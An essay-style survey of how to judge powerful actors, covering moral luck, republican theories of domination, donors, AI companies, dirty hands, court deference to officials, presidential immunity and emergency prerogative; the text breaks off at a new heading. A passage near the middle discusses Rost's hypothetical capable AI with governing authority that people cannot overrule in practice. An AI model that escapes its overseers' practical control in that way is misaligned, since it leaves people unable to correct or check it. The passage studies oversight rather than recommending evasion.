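Bjornsson and Khoury seem to disagree about a case in which two ministers delete the same message with the same expectations, but another official happens to catch one of the errors in time. Bjornsson's account appears to allow more blame for the minister whose error was not caught, while Khoury's does not. This matters for powerful people because small differences in luck can greatly change the effects of what they do.

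A further difficulty is that the clerk may never have had to decide whether to let a hundred thousand households go short, and he might have deleted the message too if he had been the minister.

### The case against blaming power

*Powerless Moral Evaluation*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2020, bases a general objection on that possibility. It argues that people's actions depend on both their intentions and their abilities, but only their intentions are evidence of their character. A good person would not become bad merely by becoming president of the United States. Stalin would still have been a terrible man if somebody had imprisoned him just before he could expand the gulags. An observer who judges character by deeds without allowing for power will therefore exaggerate both the virtues and the vices of powerful people.

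Suppose an official commits 20 wrongs in 10,000 decisions, and a private citizen commits 1 in 50. The official commits twenty times as many wrongs, but at a tenth of the rate (0.2% against 2%). The essay makes the same point about a supermarket chain a hundred times the size of a family shop. If the two are equally well motivated, we should expect the chain to do about a hundred times as much harm, and the essay's author had never seen the chain's critics ask whether it does more than that.

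One wrong in fifty decisions is very little evidence that the citizen is less careful than the official, since a citizen exactly as careful as the official would have about one chance in ten of committing at least one wrong. Dividing by opportunities suits some wrongs better than others. An official who decides thousands of benefit claims will inevitably misjudge a few, so a rate is a fair measure of her care. But a surgeon who deliberately killed 20 of his 10,000 patients could not defend himself by saying he had spared 99.8% of them. And even if the official has the better character, she still owes an answer to each of the 20 people she wronged.

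The essay adds that the error works mainly against the powerful, because most people give harms more weight than benefits. This follows only if the weighted harms exceed the benefits, or if people refuse to let benefits offset harms at all. Suppose the family shop does 10 units of good and 2 of harm, and people count each unit of harm six times. The shop scores −2, and the chain, at a hundred times the size, scores −200. If people count each unit of harm only four times, the shop scores +2 and the chain scores +200, so the chain looks much better than it should.

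The essay's most persuasive example is about revolutions. Rebels usually start with a cleaner record than the government, partly because they have never had the power to commit large crimes. Early supporters mistake this for virtue and realize their mistake after the rebels win. This is a good reason not to assume that powerless people would govern better, but it doesn't show that the old government deserved any less blame for what it did.

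Philosophers call the underlying problem moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* entry describes a conflict between the intuition that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control and our constant practice of judging them for things that depend on luck. Kant thought a good will keeps its worth even if misfortune leaves it unable to achieve anything. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, traces the recent debate to Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. In Nagel's example, a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 lives harmlessly in Argentina but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed, so he may differ from the real officer only in where he happened to be.

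Power is partly luck of this kind, but most politicians worked hard for their positions and knew what decisions came with them, so luck excuses a minister less than it would excuse a hereditary king. The role of luck also doesn't imply that people should blame the powerful less. If the clerk would have done what the minister did in the same position, people could treat them equally by thinking worse of the clerk. In practice this is rarely possible, because nobody knows what most clerks would do in high office.

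*Powerless Moral Evaluation* still accepts higher standards for powerful people, because they can do more harm. On its view, the public could insist that the minister report her error to parliament while the clerk tells only a supervisor. But it denies that the size of her misdeeds shows how bad her character is. One reader replied that judging the powerful is more useful, because theirs is the behaviour one most wants to change. That may justify criticising them more often and more loudly, but it doesn't show that they deserve it more.

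### How people assign blame in practice

Ordinary observers tend to blame the higher-ranking person more. In *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility*, Willemsen and Newen (2025) asked people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about two agents who make a decision together. In all five countries, participants blamed the higher-ranking agent more and thought that agent had done more to cause the result. The size of the difference varied with how each culture understands hierarchy. But the roles also came with different duties to care for others, so participants may have been responding to those duties rather than to rank itself.

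*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports four studies with a total of 2,744 participants, all paid online workers. The researchers publicly registered their plans before collecting the data. In one study, participants imagined either powerful or powerless people, then rated how typical it would be for those people to lie, cheat or otherwise behave immorally. The average rating was 4.74 out of 7 for the powerful and 3.61 for the powerless.

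A later study is more relevant to blame. All 964 participants read that a man called John had underpaid his taxes, and that it was unclear whether he had meant to. Some read that John could do whatever he wanted, and others that he could not. The researchers separately varied whether he had employees and influence over other people. Participants were more inclined to think he had underpaid on purpose when he could do whatever he wanted (an average rating of 3.53 out of 7, against 2.75 when he could not) and when he had influence (3.41, against 2.87 when he did not). Both differences appeared again in a fourth study with 983 people, although an unexpected pattern from the second study did not.

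Participants also recommended harsher punishment for the more powerful John, but the effects were small and arose because people thought he was more likely to have acted deliberately. They were filling a gap in the evidence with an assumption about powerful people, much as Acton told historians to do, rather than blaming a powerful man more for the same deliberate act. Even so, every average rating of whether he acted deliberately was below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole leaned towards an honest mistake whatever John's position.

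We have reason to doubt such judgments even when they are widespread. *Blame for me and Not for Thee* (Argetsinger, 2022) argues that people predictably misjudge the responsibility of anyone with much more or much less social power than themselves. Argetsinger's remedy is a norm he calls "Powerful Restraint", under which powerful people would blame the socially dispossessed less often, and others would press the powerful to comply. He doesn't propose a matching norm to protect the powerful, but if the distortion works in both directions, people with little power may judge the powerful as unreliably as the powerful judge them.

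Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently and can see the relevant facts. The participants who judged John knew almost nothing about him except his position, so their agreement can't show what he intended. Even if they were right that powerful people cheat on their taxes more often, they could still have been wrong about John. Agreement across five countries also doesn't rule out a bias that people in all five share.

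To test whether power itself makes people blame a wrongdoer more, participants in a study would have to believe that the clerk and the minister differed only in power. Both would need to have the same motive, know the same facts, owe the same duties and expect to do the same harm. If participants still blamed the minister more, that would show how people assign blame, but showing that she deserved it would take a further argument.

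## The view that good motives do not excuse unaccountable power

In the comparison between the minister and the clerk, both had already done wrong. Republican philosophers, named after the ancient Roman republic and not the American party, object to some kinds of power before anybody has misused them. Their usual example is a slave with a kindly master. The law allows the master to whip him at any time, but the master leaves him alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with your choices, this slave has a good deal of it.

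The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes an odd consequence of defining freedom as the absence of interference. A kind master's slave would be freer than a cruel master's slaves, and he would become freer still as he learned to stay on his master's good side. Republicans accept that he would be better off but deny that he would be freer, because he would still need his master's permission for everything. They call his situation domination, which means being subject to someone who could interfere with you at will, even if that person never does. The master might change his mind or leave the slave to a crueller heir, a danger that John Locke also saw in good princes.

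Republicans therefore judge power by whether anyone can check it, not by whether its holder means well. A slave who knows that his master has good aims can predict how the master will probably behave, but not whether anyone could stop him if he behaved differently. Writers of "mirror for princes" books tried to improve rulers' characters, whereas republicans would rather limit what a ruler can do or make his subjects less dependent on him. They would treat a safety-motivated actor the same way, since someone who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may still dominate the people he wants to protect.

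### What makes power arbitrary

Philip Pettit, who worried that rules designed for knaves might spoil honest people, has also done more than anyone to develop this idea of freedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that someone interferes with you when they remove one of your options, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. The power to interfere is arbitrary when only its holder's will controls it. An employer who could fire you for your political opinions has arbitrary power over your speech, even if he lets everyone say what they like at election time.

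"Arbitrary" here doesn't mean unjust or unpredictable. If it did, a kindly master could claim that his power wasn't arbitrary because he used it well.

Pettit thinks a power of this kind makes a person unfree only if it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing your own affairs. He sees no need to guard against trivial penalties. His rule of thumb is that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye, without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere with them.

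Someone can interfere with you without dominating you. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses to hand it over at once, he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that, on Pettit's theory, Bob would dominate her if he kept the key for reasons of his own, whether out of concern for her welfare or out of spite.

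Republican theorists disagree about who has to control the power. For the political theorist Frank Lovett, power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably constrain it. Pettit and others think that the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. If a foreign regulator imposed strict public rules on a company whose customers had no say in them, the company's power might pass Lovett's test but would fail Pettit's. Rules that the company wrote itself and could rewrite at any time would satisfy neither test.

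Pettit (2012) argued in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it equally. Control must be shared because nobody can control a whole state alone, and it must be equal because a citizen with more control than the rest could dominate them. In the 2026 paper, he says this would require a right to leave the country, laws that treat like cases alike, independent courts, elections, and ways to contest decisions in court, in the media and on the streets. Someone who learns that the government will build a prison behind her house should then have good reason to see it as tough luck, because the system would have reached the same decision even if no official had been hostile to her. Pettit offers this sketch to show that the idea is coherent, and leaves open whether anyone could build institutions that meet this standard.

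### Donors and guardians

Private people can dominate others too, and Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and by private parties (*dominium*), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude. A rich donor can reshape a country's schools with the help of tax breaks, and voters can't remove him if he does it badly. Reich would still keep foundations because he thinks they can fund long experiments that governments and businesses avoid. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that generosity can be paternalistic when donors substitute their judgment for the recipients' on matters that are the recipients' business.

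Suppose a donor offers a poor town a new school on condition that it uses his curriculum. The offer isn't interference by Pettit's definition, because the town can refuse it and keep its old school. But if the town accepts and closes the old school, the donor can threaten to leave its children without a school. He may never consider doing so, but the town council will probably hesitate to criticise his curriculum.

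In his 2019 essay *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that billionaires who stopped giving would often spend the money on themselves, and that attacking them for giving could make them give less. This is a good reason to let people make large gifts, but a weaker reason against asking the donor to guarantee the school ten years of funding or to give the town a seat on its board. Some donors would withdraw if a town asked for these things, but many would probably agree.

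Other people claim power because they think they know better. The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a supposedly wiser class guardianship. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his argument that guardians would need knowledge and virtue that are practically impossible to attain, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. We would still have to ask whether it had the virtue. We would also have to consider the philosopher David Estlund's objection that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others. For example, a doctor may know exactly what you should eat but have no right to make you eat it.

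### AI companies and AI that governs

Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's ideas to companies that run social media and AI systems. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but objects that a private company was deciding who could stand for election. He makes the same complaint about Elon Musk, who agreed to some of the Turkish government's demands to censor posts on X before an election, a decision over which Turkish users had no authority.

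Hamilton's everyday examples are less convincing. In one, a man has to shop for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and by Pettit's standard they are probably too low to make anyone unfree. He also argues that the power to shape people's opinions is objectionable even if, as some recent research suggests, social media algorithms do less harm than people feared. That is right if the companies could change many more minds by trying, but otherwise they have much less power than Hamilton thinks.

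Hamilton argues that people who dislike these companies would almost have to abandon the internet to avoid them, and would still live under politicians whom other users had elected. He wants users to be able to see why an algorithm recommends something and to override it, and he wants international bodies to oversee companies that operate in many countries. He counts it as progress that some platforms already let users hide content or refuse tracking. However, a company that can remove these controls whenever it likes has given up little power, and so has an AI company that could dissolve the oversight board it set up.

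Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that automation might also reduce domination. A loan officer can turn down an applicant because she dislikes him or is hungry. An algorithm has no will of its own, but its owners do, so Sparks and Jayaram would want citizens to have equal influence over the people who use it and to be able to challenge its decisions.

Rost considers a far more capable AI that has legal authority over a limited area, such as monitoring threats to human survival. He assumes that it tries to do its job, that it needs regular reauthorisation and that humans have the legal right to shut it down. He thinks it would still dominate people if they couldn't overrule it in practice. Central bankers also know more than the politicians who oversee them, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace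 them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, but in Rost's case they would all weaken together because each requires overseers who can judge the AI's work for themselves. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, and Rost argues that this leaves them nothing to reform when the problem is the gap in ability itself.

A critic could say that Rost built this result into the case by imagining an AI that nobody can evaluate. Rost replies that his criteria produce mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the criteria don't rule out everything, but his conclusion still depends on how well people could judge a system more capable than themselves. Patients can't follow everything a surgeon does, but they can find another surgeon if too many operations go wrong. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas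 where people can assess its results, and having several AIs check one another.

### Whether unlikely interference makes people less free

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's main critics, think only actual or probable interference reduces freedom. They see the republican idea as an obscure way of saying that people want to be secure from interference. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but spends his life foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them less free.

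Measuring freedom by the probability of interference has awkward results. Suppose an empire neglects a colony so much that it has only a 1% chance each year of seizing the colonists' savings. After independence, their own government taxes them every year. By this measure, the colonists may have been freer under the empire. The English writer Joseph Priestley disagreed in the case of the lightly governed American colonies, because a government that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

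Pettit accepts that likely interference is more worrying than unlikely interference. But he thinks the kindly master's slave also has a complaint that doesn't depend on probability, which is that somebody already has power over him. Simpson worries that arguments about whether to call this a loss of freedom end in a standoff over words. The practical difference between the views may also be smaller than it looks. A 1% chance of interference each year adds up to a 26% chance over thirty years, so even someone who cares only about probabilities has reason to want a legal limit on the empire. Carter and Kramer's view does differ in giving good motives some weight, since they make interference less likely.

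### Whether anyone could be free from domination

Simpson himself objects that nobody could have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, though none could do it alone. If one master is hostile and the other two refuse to help him, the slave depends on the goodwill of both. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before the slave was in danger, but he would still be wise to flatter them, and Simpson concludes that they dominate him too. Everyone who lives among other people is in this position, because enough of their neighbours could always join forces against them.

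Pettit can't simply deny that loose groups of people have power, because he relies on one such group, the citizens, to keep the state in check. Simpson argues that if the citizens can act together, they dominate each individual, and if they can't, the state dominates everyone.

Pettit replies that a group that might form differs from one that already has power over you. Citizens who check a government follow existing plans, such as voting or going to court, and none of these is a plan to persecute a neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan to attack cyclists. A group does dominate you if its members know the others would back them. Pettit's example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the rest would support him if he told you to get out.

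One of Simpson's cases tests this reply. A Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, takes water from a well that higher castes also use, in a village where everyone has sincerely given up caste prejudice. Pettit can say the man is free because no villager could find an accomplice. But then his freedom depends on the villagers' convictions, and Simpson seems right that institutions can't protect people unless their neighbours have some civic virtue.

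This does little to help a single powerful actor. A villager who turned hostile would achieve nothing while the others stayed decent, but a master, or a company that can act alone, could do harm without anyone's help. Simpson would go further and accept that anyone with enough inner restraint poses no threat to freedom, which seems to make the kindly master's slave free after all. For him, the wrong lies in the slave's inferior status, an idea the philosopher Niko Kolodny has developed at length.

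According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks a stronger person makes a weaker one inferior only if the stronger uses or endorses the power, or the weaker submits to it. Pettit objects that, on this view, Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, would have no problem if her husband meant her nothing but good and regretted the power the law gave him. Kolodny's view gives good attitudes more weight than Pettit's does. But it would help a reluctant ruler more than someone who seeks power to do good, because welcoming power over others is one way of endorsing it.

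### Domination without blame

A person can dominate others without being a bad person. Suppose every well in a village dries up except the one on Anna's land. She now has power over her neighbours, and unless a law or agreement limits it, they depend on her goodwill for water. She has done nothing wrong, and she may be the kindest person in the village. Pettit writes that people can have a complaint about domination even when nobody has committed an offence, and that they may have to address it to a bystander who could put things right, usually the state. He warns that turning such complaints into accusations can distract people from reforming their institutions.

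The same applies to a company whose technology becomes powerful before any government has tried to regulate it. Its leaders aren't to blame merely for holding power that nobody else has offered to constrain, though they may be to blame for how they got it or what they do with it. Anna's neighbours could reasonably ask for a law that guarantees them water, and they could blame her if she campaigned against it on the grounds that she had always been generous.

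## The case for giving holders of power more latitude

Even a government that its citizens can check does things that no private person may do. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that a poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, while a government that takes part of the rich man's salary under threat of prison and gives some of it to the poor man is collecting taxes and paying welfare. People who want to give officials more latitude start from cases like this because they think public office changes what we may fairly demand of a person.

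Nagel thought officials may give results more weight than private people may, and use force that private people may not, because they act for institutions that serve very large numbers of people. In return, they have to be more impartial. A minister may not give her brother a job in the ministry, for example, though a shop owner may hire a relative. Nagel also thought there were limits to what institutions may do to people, and that officials can be blamed for crossing them. In his view the great crimes of modern times were public ones, and the people who commit them often feel shielded by their roles.

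The sociologist Max Weber had made a similar case in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Someone with what he called an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God or to other people. A pacifist with this ethic who refuses to arm his country will blame the invaders if it falls. Weber thought politicians need an ethic of responsibility, which makes them answer for the foreseeable results of what they do, including results that depend on other people's ordinary faults. This gives a leader more freedom in choosing means, but a minister whose policy foreseeably ruins a region can't excuse herself by saying that she meant well.

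### Dirty hands

Leaders who accept Weber's ethic will sometimes have to choose between breaking a moral rule and allowing a disaster. A leader has "dirty hands" when they do what is best overall by doing something that remains morally wrong. The idea goes back to Machiavelli, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, but the political theorist Michael Walzer gave it its modern name, adapted from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

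*Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) uses two cases. In one, an honest candidate can win an important election only by promising a dishonest local party boss four years of school building contracts. In the other, a politician who won office by promising to end a colonial war flies to the colony to negotiate. Rebels there have hidden bombs that are set to go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours, and his officials hold a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. The politician orders the leader tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

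Walzer thought the politician may have been right to give the order but was still guilty of a moral crime. He argued that the politician's supporters should want him to believe he is guilty, because that belief is the only evidence he can offer that he is both willing to govern and good enough to do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams added a practical reason in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978). Only leaders who hate doing wrong when it is necessary are likely to refrain when it isn't. A leader who orders torture without distress may order it next time to save a few days of police work.

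Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, reply that if the order saved the most lives, the politician did nothing wrong. He may feel terrible, and it may even be useful for leaders to feel that way, but he has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer answered with the example of firing squads, whose commanders sometimes load a few of the rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he killed anyone. If the execution is just, we can be glad when this trick spares a soldier pain. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, he can't have taken that belief very seriously.

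This shows that we treat some guilt as more than a painful feeling, but a utilitarian could still say that the soldier is mistaken in thinking he did wrong. Walzer's position is more persuasive when we consider the person who was wronged. The captured rebel may have argued against the bombing at his organisation's meetings, and Walzer held that he didn't deserve torture either way. The rebel seems to have a complaint against the politician even if everyone in the apartments survives. Walzer noted that the philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still owe reparations. One could accept this without calling the politician a criminal.

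### Right, excusable or hard to judge

Suppose a newspaper reports the torture a year later. The politician's defenders might say he was right because he saved hundreds of lives. They might say he was wrong but deserves less blame than usual because he had only hours to decide. Or they might say his critics are in no position to judge because they haven't seen the intelligence he saw. Politicians and their supporters often move between these defences, but each has different consequences.

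| Defence | What it needs | What follows if it succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He was right | Evidence that the torture was necessary | He could do it again in the same circumstances |
| He was wrong but excusable | Evidence of pressure, confusion or honest error | The rule against torture stands, and he owes the victim an apology |
| Outsiders can't judge | Evidence that he knew important things they don't | Nobody outside can blame him yet, or praise him |

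Walzer borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between excuses, which typically admit a fault, and justifications, which typically deny one. He found both in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind," where "I must" is an excuse and "to be kind" is a justification. Creighton's plea for the popes was mostly an excuse, since he agreed that an official's wrong is still a wrong.

The problem of dirty hands doesn't fit neatly in the table, because Walzer's politician can say that he did the best thing overall but can't claim to be innocent. The defence that outsiders can't judge is the weakest of the three, because it no longer applies once outsiders can read the files. A leader who relies on it while keeping the files closed is asking outsiders to trust him permanently.

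The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a version of this argument for the heads of AI companies. Replying on LessWrong to a critic of Anthropic, he wrote that outsiders underestimate how many things these leaders have to handle, and how easily even a broadly trustworthy person fails at a few of them. He also admitted he didn't know how to weigh this against the risk of trusting the companies too readily, which he thought the online community he was writing for had usually done. He wanted critics to make fewer accusations and show in detail which clear standard a company had broken.

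Ngo's point partly excuses busy people and partly limits what we can infer from their conduct. If they often break promises by accident, a broken promise is weak evidence about their honesty. But accidents should happen more or less at random. Suppose a chief executive makes 100 promises, half of which would cost her company money to keep, and breaks ten. If she simply loses track of things, about five of the ten should be costly ones. The chance of nine or more being costly is less than 1%. Costly promises may take more work, so a pattern like this wouldn't prove bad faith, but it would make overwork a much less plausible explanation. Leaders also choose how much to take on, and they can put someone else in charge of the promises that matter most.

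### When judges trust officials

Under the presumption of regularity, American courts assume that officials acted properly when outsiders don't know whether they did. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, writes that judges ordinarily trust an agency's account of how it reached its decision, which records it relied on and what its reasons were. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) points out that private litigants get no such advantage.

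The presumption is sensible if officials usually tell the truth, because judges would otherwise spend months re-examining routine decisions. But it can keep people from getting the evidence they need to challenge it. Someone who suspects an agency is hiding its real reasons usually has to show bad faith before a court will order the agency to hand over more documents, and the best evidence of bad faith may be in those documents.

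In 2025 and 2026, plaintiffs often found the evidence in public. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* describes mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government said the layoffs were meant to improve efficiency, but officials had said publicly that they wanted to shut the department down. The judge noticed the mismatch and ordered the department to produce more records. Judges have also set the presumption aside when the government's factual claims were wrong. ProPublica reported in 2026 that Judge Lauren King did so in a Washington state immigration case because the government's filings contained numerous errors and contradicted one another.

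Other judges have gone further and suggested that the government lost the presumption through its conduct across many cases. In August 2025, Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the president may have forfeited it in six months. Judge Christine O'Hearn, in New Jersey, said she would no longer accept the government's statements of fact unless someone with personal knowledge swore to them. In May 2026, Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, wrote that the presumption "no longer holds" after finding that prosecutors had misled courts while seeking transgender children's medical records.

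Evidence that a government lied in one case can be a fair reason to check what it tells another court, much as a suspicious payment is more incriminating in a group with a high rate of guilt. But the published counts don't give a rate. By March 2026, Just Security had identified 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the government's factual claims, but it didn't compare them with the total number of cases in which the government made such claims. About half of the more than 40 rulings that ProPublica found on the presumption came from districts where Democratic nominees often hear challenges to Trump's policies. Republican appointees have reached similar conclusions, though, including McElroy and Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota.

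The Justice Department defended its lawyers' good faith to ProPublica and said that a chief judge had overruled an order by Zia Faruqui, one of the first magistrate judges to question the presumption. Appeals courts reversed at least 11 rulings against Trump in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appellate court rejections in Trump cases highlight mounting tension in the judiciary*, although they may have decided those cases on other points of law.

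The Supreme Court has not clearly settled the question. In *Trump v. Cook* it remarked that judges need not be naive, but it decided the case, by five votes to four, on narrower grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president had not given the governor the notice and hearing the law required, and that the Court left open whether he had good cause to remove her. Even so, Just Security quotes Vermeule, the critic of constitutional precautions, complaining that the majority had casually endorsed looking for pretexts behind a president's decisions.

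### Immunity and the fear of timid leaders

Officials can lose the presumption of regularity and still have immunity, which stops a court from holding them liable even for a proven wrong. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), six Supreme Court justices ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. Prosecutors can overcome presumptive immunity only by showing that applying the criminal law to the act would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch.

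The majority's main concern was that the threat of prosecution would make presidents timid. In 1982 the Court had protected former presidents from lawsuits for damages over official acts, because worrying about such lawsuits might make a president too cautious. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that prison is a much greater deterrent than damages, and that a president who fears it might choose a policy that is safer for himself over the one that serves the public best.

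Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, thought prosecution was less likely than a lawsuit to frighten an honest president. Anyone with a grievance can sue, but a federal prosecutor has to persuade a grand jury to indict and then a unanimous trial jury to convict. She also pointed out that every previous president had believed he could face prosecution after leaving office and had governed boldly anyway, and she thought some caution about committing crimes was healthy.

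Her historical argument is strong but not conclusive. Before 2023, no former president had faced federal charges for acts in office, so earlier presidents may have thought the risk too small to worry about. Future presidents might worry more, particularly if they expected their successors to bring weak charges out of revenge. Immunity would remove that worry, but it would also protect presidents who had committed crimes. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) also criticises the ruling on other grounds, including that the Constitution's text doesn't mention presidential immunity.

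Sotomayor preferred defences that fit the particular act. Courts have long accepted, for example, that a speed limit needn't apply to a police officer chasing a criminal. This is Nagel's point on a small scale, because the officer's role makes it right to do something that would be wrong for other drivers. By contrast, under the immunity that the Supreme Court gave presidents, judges deciding whether an act was official may not ask about the president's motives. A president who orders an investigation out of spite therefore gets the same protection as one who orders it to catch a spy. A sincere wish to protect the public gives a president no extra protection, so the ruling isn't a safety exception. It also doesn't imply that the president did right or has an excuse.

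### Many hands, and a penalty afterwards

Walzer's cases have one decision-maker, who knows what he is ordering. Governments and large companies rarely work like this. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In a more realistic version of the torture case, an analyst judges that the prisoner probably knows about the bombs, a lawyer calls the methods legal, the politician approves them and an interrogator carries them out. The politician can say that he relied on expert advice, the advisers can say that they decided nothing, and the interrogator can say that he followed orders.

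Each of these excuses may have some merit, but together they could leave nobody to blame for torturing an innocent man. Thompson wanted to ask what each official contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently, rather than blame only the person at the top or blame everyone equally. An analyst who exaggerated her confidence might then deserve more blame than the politician who believed her. Answering these questions requires records of who said what, so a leader who wants allowances for the difficulty of the job has a reason to keep them.

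Walzer had reservations about excusing leaders. He admired the inner life of Weber's ideal politician, who does terrible things for good ends and suffers for it. But he noted that such a man decides his own punishment, and nobody else can check how much he suffers, if at all. Walzer preferred the view he found in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for their cause and accept execution for it. He thought we should honour a politician with dirty hands for the good he did, but also impose a particular penalty for the particular crime he committed, after which his hands would be as clean as anyone's can be.

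Walzer compared leaders with dirty hands to people who practice civil disobedience, who break the law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The leaders break moral rules for reasons of state and usually go unpunished, and Walzer saw no authority that could reliably punish them. The 2024 ruling has since barred the criminal prosecution of former American presidents for at least some official acts, though voters, journalists and historians can still condemn them.

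The argument about timidity applies to Walzer's penalty too. A politician who expected ten years in prison for saving the apartment buildings might let the bombs go off. But a public inquiry, compensation for the prisoner and the politician's resignation might be enough to make leaders hesitate. Walzer wanted the stakes to be high because politicians can never be certain that breaking a rule will work, and he didn't want them to do it too quickly or too often. A politician who would torture a man to save hundreds of people, but not if he would lose his job for it, may not believe the torture is as necessary as he claims.

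## The case for an exception when power is used to prevent catastrophe

The politician who ordered the torture broke one rule to stop bombs that were due to go off within a day. A safety exception could allow much more. It might let a government ignore the law during a disaster, or watch everybody in case one person is planning a massacre. In its newest form, it would let a company build a dangerous technology because a more careless company would otherwise build it first. Each depends on a claim about what would happen without the permission.

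### Rulers who act outside the law

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire that has reached the house next door. The law protects the house, but obeying it strictly might let the street burn down. Locke thought that someone who breaks the law in such a case may deserve a reward and a pardon, and that rulers sometimes have to act similarly. He called this power of rulers "prerogative" and defined it as the power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He thought rulers needed it because the legislature may not be sitting when danger comes, has too many members to decide quickly, and can't foresee every accident.

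Rulers hold this power on trust. For Locke, a king who uses it for his own benefit has gone beyond his prerogative, because nobody ever had a right to harm the people. The people may also limit the power by law whenever they like, without taking anything that belonged to the king. Locke observed that the English had allowed their best kings the widest prerogative because they saw that the results were good. But he warned that a worse king will treat a good king's actions as a precedent and claim the same freedom as a right of his office. This was the basis for the saying that the reigns of good princes were "always most dangerous to the liberties of their people".

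Locke also asked who should judge whether a ruler had used the power well. He thought its effects on the people would usually make this easy to decide. But if the legislature can meet only when the king calls it, there is "no judge on earth" between them, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting the king. Locke expected them to do this only when most of them felt the harm. His answer works tolerably well for burning streets, where the neighbours can see whether there was a fire, but badly when the danger is secret or would kill everybody before they could object.

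Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, set a much stricter test because he was considering the deliberate killing of innocent people. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and required that the danger be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. The imminent loss of a province doesn't qualify, nor does a massacre that might happen in ten years. Walzer also warned that words like "emergency" and "crisis" prepare our minds for brutality, and he thought Churchill had exaggerated when he used the phrase in 1939.

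In Walzer's view, Britain's danger met both requirements from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could attack Germany. The bombers were so inaccurate that the smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city. According to a 1941 study that Walzer cites, about two-thirds of the planes attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. On these grounds, Walzer hesitantly defended the early decision to bomb German cities.

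British bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and Walzer called it the crucial precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombs. The justification also changed later in the war, when Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that destroying cities was the only way to end the fighting quickly. That argument applies even without an emergency, since almost any army would like a war to end sooner. Locke had worried that a later ruler would misuse a good ruler's precedent, but in this case the same government kept following its own precedent after the original reason had gone.

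Walzer thought, with some worry, that a threat to a single nation could be a supreme emergency. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether an enemy could then use the exception too. A commander on the wrong side of a war might sincerely believe that defeat would mean the end of his people. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exception as tightly confined and describes it as one for nations fighting a just war. This excludes aggressors in principle, but they usually think their own war is just.

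### Watching everyone in advance

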